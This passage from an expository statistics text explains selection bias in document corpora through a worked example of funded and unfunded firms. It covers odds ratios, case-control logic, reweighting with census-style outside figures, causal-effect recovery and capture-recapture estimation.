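Theorem 1 also applies with X and Y swapped. To test whether P(x | y), the frequency of a feature among units with a given outcome, is recoverable, the analyst checks whether S is independent of X given Y. This holds in the graph X → Y → S, so the share of successful firms that had funding is recoverable, although the share of funded firms that succeeded is not.

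The next table compares the population with two corpora. In one, writers cover half of funded firms and 5% of unfunded firms. In the other, they cover half of successes and 5% of failures.

| | Population | Coverage depends on funding | Coverage depends on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all firms | 15.0% | 19.1% | 63.8% |
| Success rate, funded firms | 20.0% | 20.0% | 71.4% |
| Success rate, unfunded firms | 10.0% | 10.0% | 52.6% |
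| Funded share of all firms | 50.0% | 90.9% | 59.6% |
| Funded share of successes | 66.7% | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| Funded share of failures | 47.1% | 89.9% | 47.1% |

When coverage depends on success, the corpus contains 750 successful firms, of which 500 (66.7%) had funding. The share is the same in the population, where 1,000 of 1,500 successful firms had funding. The writers covered half of all successful firms without regard to funding, so the ones they covered are a fair sample. The 425 failed firms in the corpus are likewise a fair sample of all failed firms, and 47.1% of them had funding.

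An investor who used these articles to estimate how likely a funded firm is to succeed would therefore get 71.4%, when the answer is 20%. But a historian who used them to estimate what share of successful firms had investors would get the right answer. People often confuse the two questions. A reader who learns that two-thirds of successful firms had funding may wrongly conclude that funded firms usually succeed.

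The historian also needs the failed firms to interpret the result. The 66.7% figure suggests a link between funding and success only because it is higher than the 47.1% among failed firms. A book that described only successful firms could report the first figure correctly, but readers couldn't tell from it whether funding mattered.

### Why the odds ratio survives

The historian's two percentages are enough to measure the association between funding and success. The *odds ratio* is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Funded firms have 1,000 successes and 4,000 failures, so their odds of success are 0.25. Unfunded firms have 500 successes and 4,500 failures, so their odds are 0.111. The odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25.

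In the corpus, both groups' odds are ten times too high (2.5 and 1.11), but their ratio is still 2.25. To see why, write y for success and y′ for failure. If recording depends only on the outcome, then in each funding group

odds in corpus = odds in population × P(S=1 | y) / P(S=1 | y′)

The last factor is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 in both groups, so it cancels when the analyst, who does not need to know its value, divides one group's odds by the other's.

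The *risk ratio*, which is one group's success rate divided by the other's, has no such protection. The success rate in the corpus is

P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x) × P(S=1 | y) / P(S=1 | x)

Dividing one group's rate by the other's cancels P(S=1 | y) but leaves P(S=1 | x), the share of each group that writers cover (14% of funded firms and 9.5% of unfunded firms). A population risk ratio of 2.0 therefore becomes 2.0 × 9.5 / 14 = 1.36 in the corpus.

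The firms corpus is compatible with many populations, depending on how strongly the writers favour successes. They all share the same odds ratio.

| Coverage of successes relative to failures | Success rate, funded | Success rate, unfunded | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71.4% | 52.6% | 1.36 | 2.25 |
| 2 times | 55.6% | 35.7% | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| 10 times | 20.0% | 10.0% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
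| 100 times | 2.4% | 1.1% | 2.22 | 2.25 |

The last row shows that when an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, because the odds of a rare event are almost equal to its probability. The outcome must be rare in the population, which the analyst cannot judge from a corpus where most firms succeed. Reading the odds ratio of 2.25 as "funded firms are 2.25 times as likely to succeed" would exaggerate the true risk ratio of 2.0.

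The idea comes from *case-control studies* in medicine, in which researchers select people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), then compare how many in each group had some earlier exposure. This is much cheaper than following a large population until a few people fall ill. Because the researchers choose how many cases and controls to include, the share of people in the study who have the disease does not show how common it is in the population. In *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies*, Coston and Kennedy (2022) trace the solution to the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who used the symmetry of the odds ratio in 1951.

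The odds ratio is the same in either direction. Among successful firms, the odds of having had funding are 1,000 to 500, or 2. Among failed firms, they are 4,000 to 4,500, or 0.889. The ratio is again 2.25. A case-control study can recover the frequency of the exposure given the disease, and this symmetry converts it into an odds ratio for the disease given the exposure.

When coverage depends only on success, the firms corpus amounts to an unplanned case-control study, with half of all successes as the cases and a twentieth of all failures as the controls. Researchers who plan such a study can make sure that exposure doesn't affect whom they select, but writers don't try to do this when they choose which firms to cover.

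### Conditions for trusting an odds ratio

Didelez and colleagues state when selection leaves an odds ratio unchanged. Let C be a set of other variables that the analyst holds fixed. The odds ratio between X and Y is the same among recorded units, among unrecorded units and in the whole population if and only if one of these holds:

- Y is independent of S given X and C.
- X is independent of S given Y and C.

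Recovering the success rate at a given X from the corpus alone requires the outcome Y to be independent of selection S given X. The odds ratio between X and Y can be recovered if either that condition holds or X is independent of S given Y. In the graph X → Y → S, the second condition holds without conditioning on any other variables.

Didelez and colleagues apply this to a case-control study of hormone replacement therapy and transient cerebral ischaemia, a temporary loss of blood supply to part of the brain. The study matched controls to cases by age, so both age and the disease affected selection. Holding age, smoking and earlier clotting disorders fixed, the odds of the disease were 1.90 times as high for former users as for women who had never used the therapy, and 2.07 times as high for women taking oestrogen.

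Such an analysis has to include age even if age is unrelated to exposure. If age and exposure both affect the disease, the disease is a collider. Selection depends on the disease, so ignoring age leaves open a path from exposure through age to selection. The researchers also cannot learn from the study how age relates to the disease, because they selected on both.

A similar condition helps when the feature affects recording through something the analyst can measure. Suppose 60% of funded firms and 20% of unfunded firms hire a publicist, and publicists have no effect on success. Coverage is 0.5 for successes and 0.05 for failures without a publicist, as before, and rises to 0.6 and 0.2 with one.

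| Firms in corpus | Funded successes | Funded failures | Unfunded successes | Unfunded failures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a publicist | 360 | 480 | 60 | 180 | 2.25 |
| Without a publicist | 200 | 80 | 200 | 180 | 2.25 |
| All | 560 | 560 | 260 | 360 | 1.38 |

The pooled figure of 1.38 is wrong because funding now affects coverage through publicists. Among firms with a publicist, and among firms without one, coverage depends only on success, so the covered firms in each group give the correct odds ratio for that group. Having a publicist is also unrelated to success once funding is known, so each group's odds ratio equals the one for all firms.

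*Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2011) applies the same reasoning to a medical study that overestimated the effect of oestrogen on cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, and women who noticed bleeding were more likely to see a doctor, so the study included too many oestrogen users. On the paper's graph, comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio for all women.

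The odds ratio can be recovered only if the graph has no arrow from the cancer to bleeding. In reality this cancer often causes bleeding, so the graph needs that arrow, which makes bleeding a direct effect of both oestrogen and the cancer and prevents recovery. Didelez and colleagues cite an earlier explanation of why oestrogen's effect on the cancer is difficult to identify from case-control studies.

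A longer paper with the same title, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), gives a general condition and shows that it is necessary and sufficient for recovering an odds ratio. The condition requires a set of measured variables that, together with Y, separates X from S or, together with X, separates Y from S. The analyst must also be able to drop these variables one at a time, and each must be independent of X given Y, or of Y given X, with the variables still in the set held fixed. Publicists can be dropped because they are independent of success given funding.

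The corpus offers a partial check on such a graph. Didelez and colleagues note that if the assumptions hold, the odds ratio should be about the same at every level of the extra variable, as it is for firms with and without publicists. A clear difference between levels would count against the graph. Similar ratios would not prove the graph right, since they could all be wrong by a similar amount.

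Sometimes the analyst can recover an odds ratio within each group but not for the whole population. For example, if coverage depends on a firm's success and its industry, the corpus gives the odds ratio for each industry. But averaging these ratios requires knowing the mix of industries among all firms, which the corpus distorts.

Even a correct average might differ from the overall odds ratio. In an example from Coston and Kennedy that involves no selection, treatment divides the odds of an outcome by 45 among women and by 45 among men, but by only about 30 among women and men together. They show that a geometric mean of the groups' odds ratios avoids part of this problem, because it equals the groups' ratio when they all have the same one. Calculating it still generally requires the population's mix of groups.

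The odds ratio may not suit outcomes that take many values, such as revenue. Didelez and colleagues show that under either of their two conditions an analyst can still test whether X and Y are associated. Given C, the two are independent in the population if and only if they are independent among recorded units. An association between funding and revenue in such a corpus would therefore also exist among all firms, though its size might differ. It would not show that funding raises revenue, since investors may pick firms that would have done well anyway.

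### How selection can reverse an association

The odds ratio is no longer protected from selection bias if writers cover funded and unfunded failures at different rates. This is plausible, because the collapse of a firm that has spent investors' money makes a better story than the closure of an unknown one. Suppose writers cover 20% of funded failures instead of 5%, and nothing else changes.

| | Successes in corpus | Failures in corpus | Success rate in corpus | True success rate |
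|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 500 | 800 | 38.5% | 20% |
| Unfunded | 250 | 225 | 52.6% | 10% |

The odds ratio in the corpus is (500 / 800) / (250 / 225) = 0.56. Funded firms appear less likely to succeed than unfunded firms, although in the population they are twice as likely to succeed. Both funding and success have arrows into S, so neither of Didelez and colleagues' conditions holds.

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, give an exact formula for the error. They write the probability of recording as

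log P(S=1 | x, y) = δ₀ + δ₁x + δ₂y + δ₃xy

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the separate effects of the feature and the outcome. The interaction, δ₃, measures how far the effect of one depends on the other. The formula is

odds ratio in corpus = odds ratio in population × exp(δ₃)

When X and Y each take two values, exp(δ₃) is a ratio calculated from the four recording probabilities. For the firms, it is the coverage of funded successes times that of unfunded failures, divided by the coverage of funded failures times that of unfunded successes. This gives (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.25, which reduces the odds ratio from 2.25 to 0.56.

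A much smaller difference in coverage would hide the association between funding and success. If writers covered 11.25% of funded failures, the odds ratio in the corpus would be exactly 1. The corpus can also overstate the association. If investors kept most of their failures out of the news, so that writers covered only 2% of these, the odds ratio would rise to 5.6.

According to the formula, selection does not change the odds ratio when funding and success affect it separately. Suppose writers cover 80% of successes and 8% of failures, regardless of funding. A crawler then collects all the coverage of funded firms but only half of the coverage of unfunded firms, again treating all coverage of a firm as one item. The corpus contains 800 successes and 320 failures among funded firms, and 200 successes and 180 failures among unfunded firms. The success rates in the corpus are wrong, and the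 funded share of successes is 80% instead of 66.7%, but the odds ratio is still 2.25.

This is a case where drawing the stages separately pays off. In a graph with a single S, both funding and success point to it, and the odds ratio appears to be lost. If the graph shows that success affects writing and funding affects crawling, Bareinboim and Pearl's condition is satisfied. Writing is independent of funding given success, and among firms that writers covered, crawling is independent of success given funding. (Among the firms missing from the corpus, the odds ratio is 0.78, so the stricter requirement of Didelez and colleagues, which includes unrecorded units, is not met.)

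Gkatzionis and colleagues find the same pattern for some non-binary outcomes. If an outcome is normally distributed with the same variance, σ², in every group, selection without an interaction shifts every group's average by the same amount, δ₂σ², so the averages in the corpus are wrong but the differences between groups are correct. An interaction changes the difference between two groups by δ₃σ².

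The corpus alone cannot show whether there is an interaction or what the rest of the graph looks like. The 1,775 firms in the reversed example could equally have come from a population in which funded firms really were less likely to succeed and writers ignored funding.

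## Adding figures that were not selected in the same way

Besides stories about individual firms, a text corpus may include census tables, company registers and survey reports, which summarise data that somebody collected without asking whether each firm was interesting. These are *outside figures*, meaning population statistics gathered without the selection at issue. (The technical papers call them external data.) A table in the corpus can still be an outside figure, because the term refers to how the statistical office gathered its numbers. The analyst has to use those numbers rather than count the table as one more document, because a count of documents would give a table covering all 10,000 firms no more weight than a profile of one founder.

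Outside figures are often available for features even when there are none for outcomes. Hünermund and Bareinboim cite the economist James Heckman's study of women's wages in the 1970s. Wages were observable only for women who had jobs, but the data gave education, number of children and husband's wage for women without jobs too.

Bareinboim and colleagues extend the definition of recoverability to cover this case. A statistic is recoverable with outside figures if any two populations that fit the graph and have the same corpus distribution and outside figures must also have the same value of the statistic. Outside figures help by ruling out populations. The rival population in the introduction produced the same corpus as the real one, but 63.8% of its firms succeeded, so a register showing that 15% of firms succeed would rule it out.

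### Reweighting the corpus

Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 firms are in big cities, where 25% succeed, and 7,000 are elsewhere, where 10% succeed. Writers cover 56% of the big-city firms and 6% of the others, whether or not a firm succeeds.

| | Firms | Share of population | Firms in corpus | Share of corpus | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big cities | 3,000 | 30% | 1,680 | 80% | 25% |
| Elsewhere | 7,000 | 70% | 420 | 20% | 10% |

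The success rate in the corpus is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%. Writers ignored success when choosing firms, so the rate within each kind of place is correct and only the mix of places is wrong. If a census table gives the true mix, the analyst can use it instead and get 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10% = 14.5%. This is the true rate, since 1,450 of the 10,000 firms succeed.

Weighting the firms makes the same correction. Each big-city firm in the corpus gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and each other firm gets 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Survey researchers call this *post-stratification*. The weights are inversely proportional to the probability of coverage, so the method is also a form of *inverse probability weighting*.

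Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 420 of the 2,100 firms in the corpus now carry 70% of the weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 820. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 820 firms drawn at random.

Bareinboim and colleagues' Theorem 2 states when such a correction is valid. Let C be a set of variables that the corpus records together with X and Y, and that the outside figures give together with X. If Y is independent of S given C and X, then P(y | x) is recoverable, and

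P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S=1) × P(c | x), summed over the values c

The first factor comes from the corpus and the second from the outside figures. In the big-city example, C is location and there is no X, so the second factor is the share of firms in each kind of place.

The theorem can also be used to correct the estimate in an earlier example, where writers chose firms by location and the success rate for funded firms in the corpus was 17.2%. If a register shows that 60% of funded firms are in the capital, weighting the corpus rates for the capital and elsewhere accordingly gives 0.6 × 16.7% + 0.4 × 25% = 20%, which is the correct rate.

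An analyst who cannot find figures on location could use figures on founders' experience instead. The bias in that example came from the path S ← location → funding ← experience → success, and conditioning on experience also blocks it. In the corpus, 275 of the 1,100 funded firms with experienced founders succeeded (25%), and none of the 500 other funded firms did. In the population, 80% of funded firms have experienced founders, so the formula again gives 0.8 × 25% = 20%. C therefore doesn't have to include whatever caused the uneven coverage.

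If success itself affects coverage, no choice of C satisfies the theorem, because nothing can block a direct arrow from Y to S. In the original corpus, where writers are ten times as likely to cover a success as a failure, funded firms make up 59.6% of the firms covered but only half of all firms. Correcting that share lowers the overall success rate only from 63.8% to 62.0%, while the true rate is 15%.

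### Finding variables to adjust for

With twenty candidate variables, an analyst looking for a suitable C could have to check more than a million subsets. Theorem 3 replaces this search with a single test. The analyst takes every variable that appears both in the corpus and in the outside figures, and keeps those that are ancestors of X, Y or S. A suitable C exists among the available variables if and only if the variables kept, together with X, d-separate Y from S.

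The test leaves out variables that do not lead to X, Y or S, because they are never needed and conditioning on them may open a path through a collider. If the test passes, a smaller set of the remaining variables may also separate Y from S, and a smaller table is easier to find.

What if the right C appears in the corpus but not in the outside figures? The second factor in the formula, P(c | x), is then unknown, but the analyst might be able to recover it in turn. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a recursive procedure for trying this. To recover the frequency of some variables given others, it goes through these steps:

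1. If the outside figures include all of the variables, use them.
2. If the graph makes the frequency the same in the corpus as in the population, use the corpus.
3. Otherwise, look for further variables in the corpus that would separate the target from S, and average over them. If their frequencies are also unknown, apply the procedure to those.
4. Split a group of variables into parts with the product rule of probability, and apply the procedure to each part.
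5. If no step applies to a single remaining variable, stop and report failure.

In the usual case, where the outside figures include X but not Y, Theorem 4 shows that the recursive procedure recovers P(y | x) only if Theorem 2 already does. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this does not prove Theorem 2's condition necessary, since another calculation might succeed where the procedure fails. Failure here is therefore less conclusive than failing the test for the corpus alone, which rules out every method that uses only the corpus.

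### Working backwards from the overall success rate

Sometimes the outside figures give the outcome and not the feature. A tax authority may know how many firms succeeded without knowing which ones had investors. Bareinboim and colleagues' Corollary 3 covers this case. In its simplest form, it requires X to be independent of S given Y, which holds in the graph X → Y → S. The corpus then gives the correct funded share of successes and of failures, and Bayes' rule turns these around:

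P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / Σ P(x | y) × P(y), where the sum is over the values of y

In the original corpus, 66.7% of successes and 47.1% of failures had funding. If the only outside figure is that 15% of all firms succeed, funded successes are 0.667 × 0.15 = 10% of all firms, and funded failures are 0.471 × 0.85 = 40%. The correct success rate for funded firms is therefore 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%. For unfunded firms, the corresponding shares are 5% and 45%, so the correct success rate is 10%.

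One number is enough because the populations that could have produced this corpus differ only in how strongly writers favoured successes. The odds of success are 750 to 425 in the corpus and 15 to 85 in the population, so writers favoured successes by a factor of ten. Dividing each group's corpus odds by ten gives the same answer as the formula.

An analyst can recover the risk ratio in a related way by combining the two samples in Schnell and Kenah's example, one representative and one selected by disease. For the firms, suppose the analyst knows only that half of all firms have funding. Funded firms make up two-thirds of successes, so the risk ratio is (0.667 / 0.5) / (0.333 / 0.5) = 2.

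In principle, the same figure also determines the overall success rate. The funded share of all firms is a weighted average of 66.7% for successful firms and 47.1% for the rest, and it equals 50% only if 15% of firms succeed. But this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the funded share. If the register put that share at 51% instead of 50%, the implied success rate would be 20%.

Corollary 3 fails when funding affects coverage as well. Consider the earlier corpus in which writers cover 20% of funded failures, which reversed the association between funding and success. The funded share of successes is still 66.7%, but the funded share of failures is 78.0% instead of 47.1%. Combining this with the correct overall rate of 15% gives

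- funded firms: 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.663) = 13.1%
- unfunded firms: 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.187) = 21.1%

The true rates are still 20% and 10%. The corrected rates look far more plausible than the raw ones (38.5% and 52.6%), but they are also in the wrong order. The formula guarantees that they average to exactly 15% across all firms whether or not its assumptions hold, so this average is not evidence that the correction worked.

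A second outside figure would expose the mistake. The calculation implies that 76.3% of all firms have funding, but a register of investments would show that the share is 50%. To correct the mistake, the analyst would also need to measure the variables that make funded failures newsworthy. The full version of Corollary 3 allows for this, provided there are outside figures on how those variables relate to success.

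### A large test against census data

Researchers can rarely check a reweighted estimate, but van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) did so in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*. UK Biobank, a medical database, invited 9.2 million people and enrolled 5.5% of them. The volunteers were healthier and better educated than the people who declined. In the 2011 census, 9.3% of the eligible population reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of the volunteers.

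The researchers combined the volunteers' records with a random sample of individual census records. They then fitted a model that predicted which source a record came from, based on characteristics such as year of birth, education, home ownership and self-reported health. Volunteers from groups that seldom took part received large weights. After weighting, the share reporting poor health rose to 8.5%.

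Selection had also distorted associations between variables. In the unweighted volunteer data, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health, whereas in the census they were more likely to. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in the associations between pairs of yes-or-no characteristics.

That figure overstates the benefit of the weights, because the researchers had used the same characteristics to build them. When they rebuilt the weights without the two variables in each association, the reduction was about 69%. This is probably a better guide to the reduction for variables that no census measures, which medical researchers usually want to study. The weights also reduced the effective sample size to 32% of the original.

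The bias in which firms get written about may be harder to correct than the bias in who volunteers. The census records many of the characteristics that lead people to volunteer, but a writer may choose a firm because of how it fared.

### How outside figures fail

Theorem 2 requires the corpus to provide a success rate for every kind of firm in the outside table, which is the positivity condition again. Suppose that 2,000 of the 7,000 firms outside big cities are in villages, and that no writer covers villages. An analyst who groups villages with towns will assume a success rate of 10% for both and estimate an overall success rate of 14.5%. If only 2% of village firms succeed, the true overall rate is 12.9%.

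Van Alten and colleagues avoided this problem by narrowing the population they were trying to represent. UK Biobank invited only people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of 22 assessment centres, so the researchers removed everyone else from the census sample. Their weights make the volunteers resemble the people invited rather than the whole of Britain.

Very thin coverage causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a corpus has 100 people from a county and only one is over 65, but the census shows that 20% of the county is in that age group. That person gets a weight of 20, so one unusual individual could change the result for the whole county.

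An added figure may use the wrong population, year or definition. In the big-city example, a census from a time when 40% of firms were in big cities would give a success rate of 16% instead of 14.5%. Working backwards from an overall rate is more sensitive to these mismatches, especially in definitions. For example, a register might count a firm as successful if it survives for five years, and half of all firms might do so. The articles define success more strictly, so putting 50% into the formula gives the wrong rates of 58.6% for funded firms and 38.6% for unfunded ones.

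To limit such mismatches, van Alten and colleagues used the census closest to recruitment, and only questions with the same or similar wording in both sources. The choice of source can change a conclusion. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* applies the census-based weights to studies that search for genetic variants associated with traits. The estimated effects grew, whereas they had mostly shrunk in earlier work that used weights from smaller data sets.

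**Too few joint tables.** Theorem 2 requires P(c | x), the mix of C within each group. For the funded firms, this requires a table of location by funding. If half of all firms are in the capital and an analyst without that table uses 50% instead of the 60% for funded firms, the estimate is 20.8% instead of 20%. The error is small here because the two shares are close.

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, note that joint tables of more than two or three variables are rarely available. Researchers often use separate totals for each variable instead. They can assume that the variables are independent and multiply their shares, or use *raking*, which adjusts the weights to match the totals for one variable, then the next, and repeats until all of them fit.

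Raking takes the associations between variables from the corpus, so it cannot correct them. Suppose an analyst using the corpus that reverses the link between funding and success knows that 15% of firms succeed and 50% have funding. Raking to these totals gives success rates of 11.4% for funded firms and 18.6% for unfunded ones. Both totals are now right, but funded firms still wrongly appear less likely to succeed than unfunded ones. Only the joint table of funding and success would correct this, and an analyst who had that table would not need the corpus.

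Giorgi and colleagues tested these methods by using the language of tweets from 6 million users in 2,041 American counties to predict each county's heart disease, suicide, life satisfaction and general health. Without weighting, the correlation between predicted and actual figures averaged 0.640. Raking to census totals for age, gender, income and education together reduced it to 0.541, and assuming independence reduced it to 0.627.

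They traced the losses to two causes. Twitter does not report users' ages or incomes, so software had to estimate them from the tweets. The software estimated a median age of about 22, while a national survey implied about 29. Some counties also had only about 100 users, so many combinations of characteristics had almost no users.

Merging small categories, pulling extreme weights towards 1 and correcting the estimated characteristics all helped. With these changes, the share of variation that the predictions explained rose by an average of 17.8% over the unweighted version. The test measured how well tweets predict differences between counties, so an error common to every county would not have lowered a method's score. The test is therefore better evidence about the noise that weighting adds than about the bias it removes.

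Some tables are published only because of what they show. Statistical offices usually publish a census whatever the result, but a trade association can choose when to release its figures. Suppose the success rate alternates between 12% and 18% each year, and the association publishes only the good years. Every table in the corpus then shows 18%. Using that figure to work backwards from the original corpus gives estimated success rates of 23.7% for funded firms and 12.1% for unfunded ones, both too high.

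A table is no longer an outside figure if its recording depends on the success rate it contains. In the selection graph, it needs its own recording indicator, with an arrow from the success rate. Research studies have the same problem when journals prefer striking results. An analyst can reduce the risk by using tables that an office publishes on a fixed schedule and checking for gaps in the series. Figures that journalists quote deserve more suspicion than the full tables they come from, since a journalist may pick the most surprising row.

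### From success rates to the effect of funding

The ten-point gap in success rates between funded and unfunded firms may partly reflect which firms investors choose. The notation P(y | do(x)) stands for how often y would occur if somebody set X to x for every unit, regardless of what would normally determine X. A *confounder* is a common cause of X and Y that makes P(y | do(x)) differ from P(y | x).

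Suppose half of all founders are experienced, and investors fund 80% of experienced founders and 20% of the others. Writers cover half of the firms with experienced founders and 5% of the rest, regardless of funding or success. The corpus then gives the right success rate for each combination of funding and experience.

| | Funded | Unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced founder | 23% | 18% |
| Inexperienced founder | 8% | 8% |
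| Raw rate in corpus | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| Weighted by experience within each funding group | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted by experience among all firms | 15.5% | 13% |

Theorem 2 weights the rates by the mix of experience within each funding group, which recovers the observed success rates of 20% and 10%. To find the effect of funding, the analyst instead weights both groups by the mix among all firms. Funding then raises the success rate by 2.5 points, from 13% to 15.5%. The increase is five points for experienced founders and zero for the others. Because experienced founders make up most of the corpus, adjusting for experience without the outside figure would give an effect of about 4.5 points.

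The general rule is Bareinboim and colleagues' *selection-backdoor criterion*. It extends an older criterion for choosing which confounders to adjust for, based on *backdoor paths*, which are paths between X and Y that begin with an arrow into X. The analyst looks for a set of variables Z and divides it into Z⁺, the variables that X does not affect, and Z⁻, the variables that it does. Z meets the criterion if:

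- Z⁺ blocks every backdoor path from X to Y.
- X and Z⁺ together block every path between Z⁻ and Y.
- X and Z together block every path between S and Y.
- The corpus records X, Y and Z, and the outside figures include Z.

Theorem 5 states that the effect is then recoverable as

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z, S=1) × P(z), summed over the values z

This requires less from the outside figures than Theorem 2 does. The analyst needs to know how common experience is among founders, but not how it relates to funding.

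The effect in this example cannot be recovered without that outside figure. In *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, Bareinboim and Tian (2015) prove that, for graphs in which the corpus records every common cause, the corpus alone is enough if and only if recording does not depend, directly or indirectly, on the outcome or on anything that affects the outcome by a route other than the treatment. This example does not meet that condition, because founders' experience affects both success and coverage.

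The second condition of the criterion excludes some tempting adjustments. Suppose funded firms hire more staff, and a large staff makes both success and coverage more likely. Comparing firms with the same number of staff would correct for the selection but also remove the part of funding's effect that works through hiring.

Bareinboim and colleagues present the criterion as sufficient, so an effect that fails it might still be recoverable. Hünermund and Bareinboim report that Correa and colleagues later found necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of adjustment. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) draws on that work to study disparities in who gets onto the liver transplant waiting list. The later formula can work with outside figures on only some of the variables in Z. The selected data then supply the distribution of the other variables within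 each level of those the outside figures cover.

### Recent estimators and how researchers tested them

With a limited sample, someone still has to estimate each factor in these formulas, and recent papers propose ways to do this.

*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) considers experiments that recruit an unrepresentative group. Random assignment removes confounding within the group, but it does not make the group resemble the population. In the paper's simulated drug trial, severely ill patients have a 70% chance of joining and mildly ill patients a 30% chance, although both kinds of patient are equally common. Weighting the results for severe and mild cases equally brought the estimates much closer to the truth.

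| Recovery rate | True | In the trial | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | 60.0% | 52.9% | 61.3% |
| New drug | 81.3% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

He and colleagues also simulated trials of 100 to 4,000 patients with a continuous outcome. As the trials grew, the distance between the corrected distribution and the true one fell from 0.130 to 0.043. The uncorrected distance stayed at about 0.34 because the extra patients were selected in the same way. The method used the correct graph in these simulations. He and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on precise outside figures and on accurate estimates within each kind of patient, which are hard to get from small samples.

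Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, drop the selection-backdoor criterion's second condition, so their method can handle the example of staff. In exchange, it generally needs outside data on X as well as Z. In the simplest version, all relationships are linear. A first regression uses the selected data to estimate how the outcome depends on funding, experience and staff. A second uses the outside data to estimate how staff depends on funding and experience. Combining them gives

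expected outcome if funding is x = b₀ + b₁x + b₂m + b₃(g₀ + g₁x + g₂m)

Here m is the average experience in the outside data, the b's come from the first regression, and the g's come from the second. One more unit of funding changes the outcome by b₁ + b₃g₁, which is its direct effect plus its effect through staff. Because the formula uses only the average of experience, some applications don't need a full joint table. For example, if there are no variables like staff, the outside data only need to include the averages of the confounders.

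Hafer and Marx tested the method by simulation, including cases where the analyst does not know about some variable. If the hidden variable affected only selection, the estimates stayed reliable, although they sometimes needed a larger sample. If it affected the outcome, the estimates became biased, whether or not it also affected selection. Even then, they were closer to the truth than estimates from an ordinary regression on the selected data.

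In a more realistic test, Hafer and Marx took 25 characteristics of 985 infants from a real health programme, then simulated the treatment and outcome so that they knew the true effect. The method recovered that effect over 1,000 runs. An earlier method that corrects only for selection recovered it only when there was no confounding.

A related method deals with people who drop out of a study before researchers can measure the outcome. *Recovery and inference of causal effects with sequential adjustment* (De Aguas, Pensar and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for confounding and dropout in a sequence of regressions, and can include variables that the treatment affects. The estimator can still approach the true effect when some of the models it relies on are wrong.

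They applied it to the national test scores of 9,352 Norwegian schoolchildren with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and found that medication had a small positive effect. This agrees with the clinical evidence, but nobody knows the true effect in that population, so the agreement is a weaker check than comparison with the census was for UK Biobank.

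## Estimating the recording process from overlaps and replications

An analyst without outside figures can sometimes use the corpus itself to estimate how much went unrecorded. The corpus has to contain either two sources that reported separately on the same population or several measurements of the same kind of quantity, so a single merged list of firms is not enough.

### The two-source estimate

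To estimate the number of fish in a pond, biologists catch some, tag them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large body of software and the number of academic articles on a topic.

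Two newspapers can replace the two catches. In an invented population separate from the 10,000 firms, newspaper A reports 400 failed firms and newspaper B reports 300, with 60 firms in both. A therefore reported 60 of the 300 failures in B, or 20%. If A was equally likely to report any other failure, its 400 failures are about 20% of the total, so about 2,000 firms failed.

In general, if A and B report n_A and n_B units, with n_AB in common, and the population has N units, then

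n_AB / n_B = n_A / N, so N = n_A × n_B / n_AB

The same sources report 900 and 800 successes, with 720 in common, which gives 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000.

| | In A | In B | In both | In at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 400 | 300 | 60 | 640 | 2,000 |
| Successes | 900 | 800 | 720 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 69.2% | 72.7% | 92.3% | 60.5% | 33.3% |

Merging the two sources gives an apparent success rate of 60.5%, but the estimated population rate is 33.3%. The sources contain mostly the same successes but mostly different failures, which suggests that many failures are in neither. An estimated 1,360 failures and 20 successes are missing from both.

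The earlier result that a success rate is unrecoverable when success affects recording still holds for a corpus treated as one list with one recording indicator. Here each source has its own indicator, and the analyst assumes the graph S_A ← Y → S_B, with no arrow between the sources and no other common cause. The sources are then independent given the outcome, so the overlap among cases with the same outcome can be used to estimate what fraction of those cases each source records, which is impossible once the lists are merged.

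### How dependence between sources changes the estimate

The calculation has to treat successes and failures separately. A has 1,300 firms and B has 1,100, with 780 in both. Using these combined counts gives an estimate of 1,833 firms instead of 3,000. Both sources are more likely to include successes than failures, so a firm in one source is more likely than average to be in the other.

Any other trait that makes some units easier for both sources to find has the same effect. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell give an example in *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths* in which half of all deaths always appear on both of two lists, and each remaining death has an independent 0.5 probability of appearing on each list. With 1,000 deaths, each list would have 750 names and 625 would be on both, so the estimate would be 900. The lists together would contain 875 names, so the estimate would account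 for only 25 of the 125 deaths missing from both.

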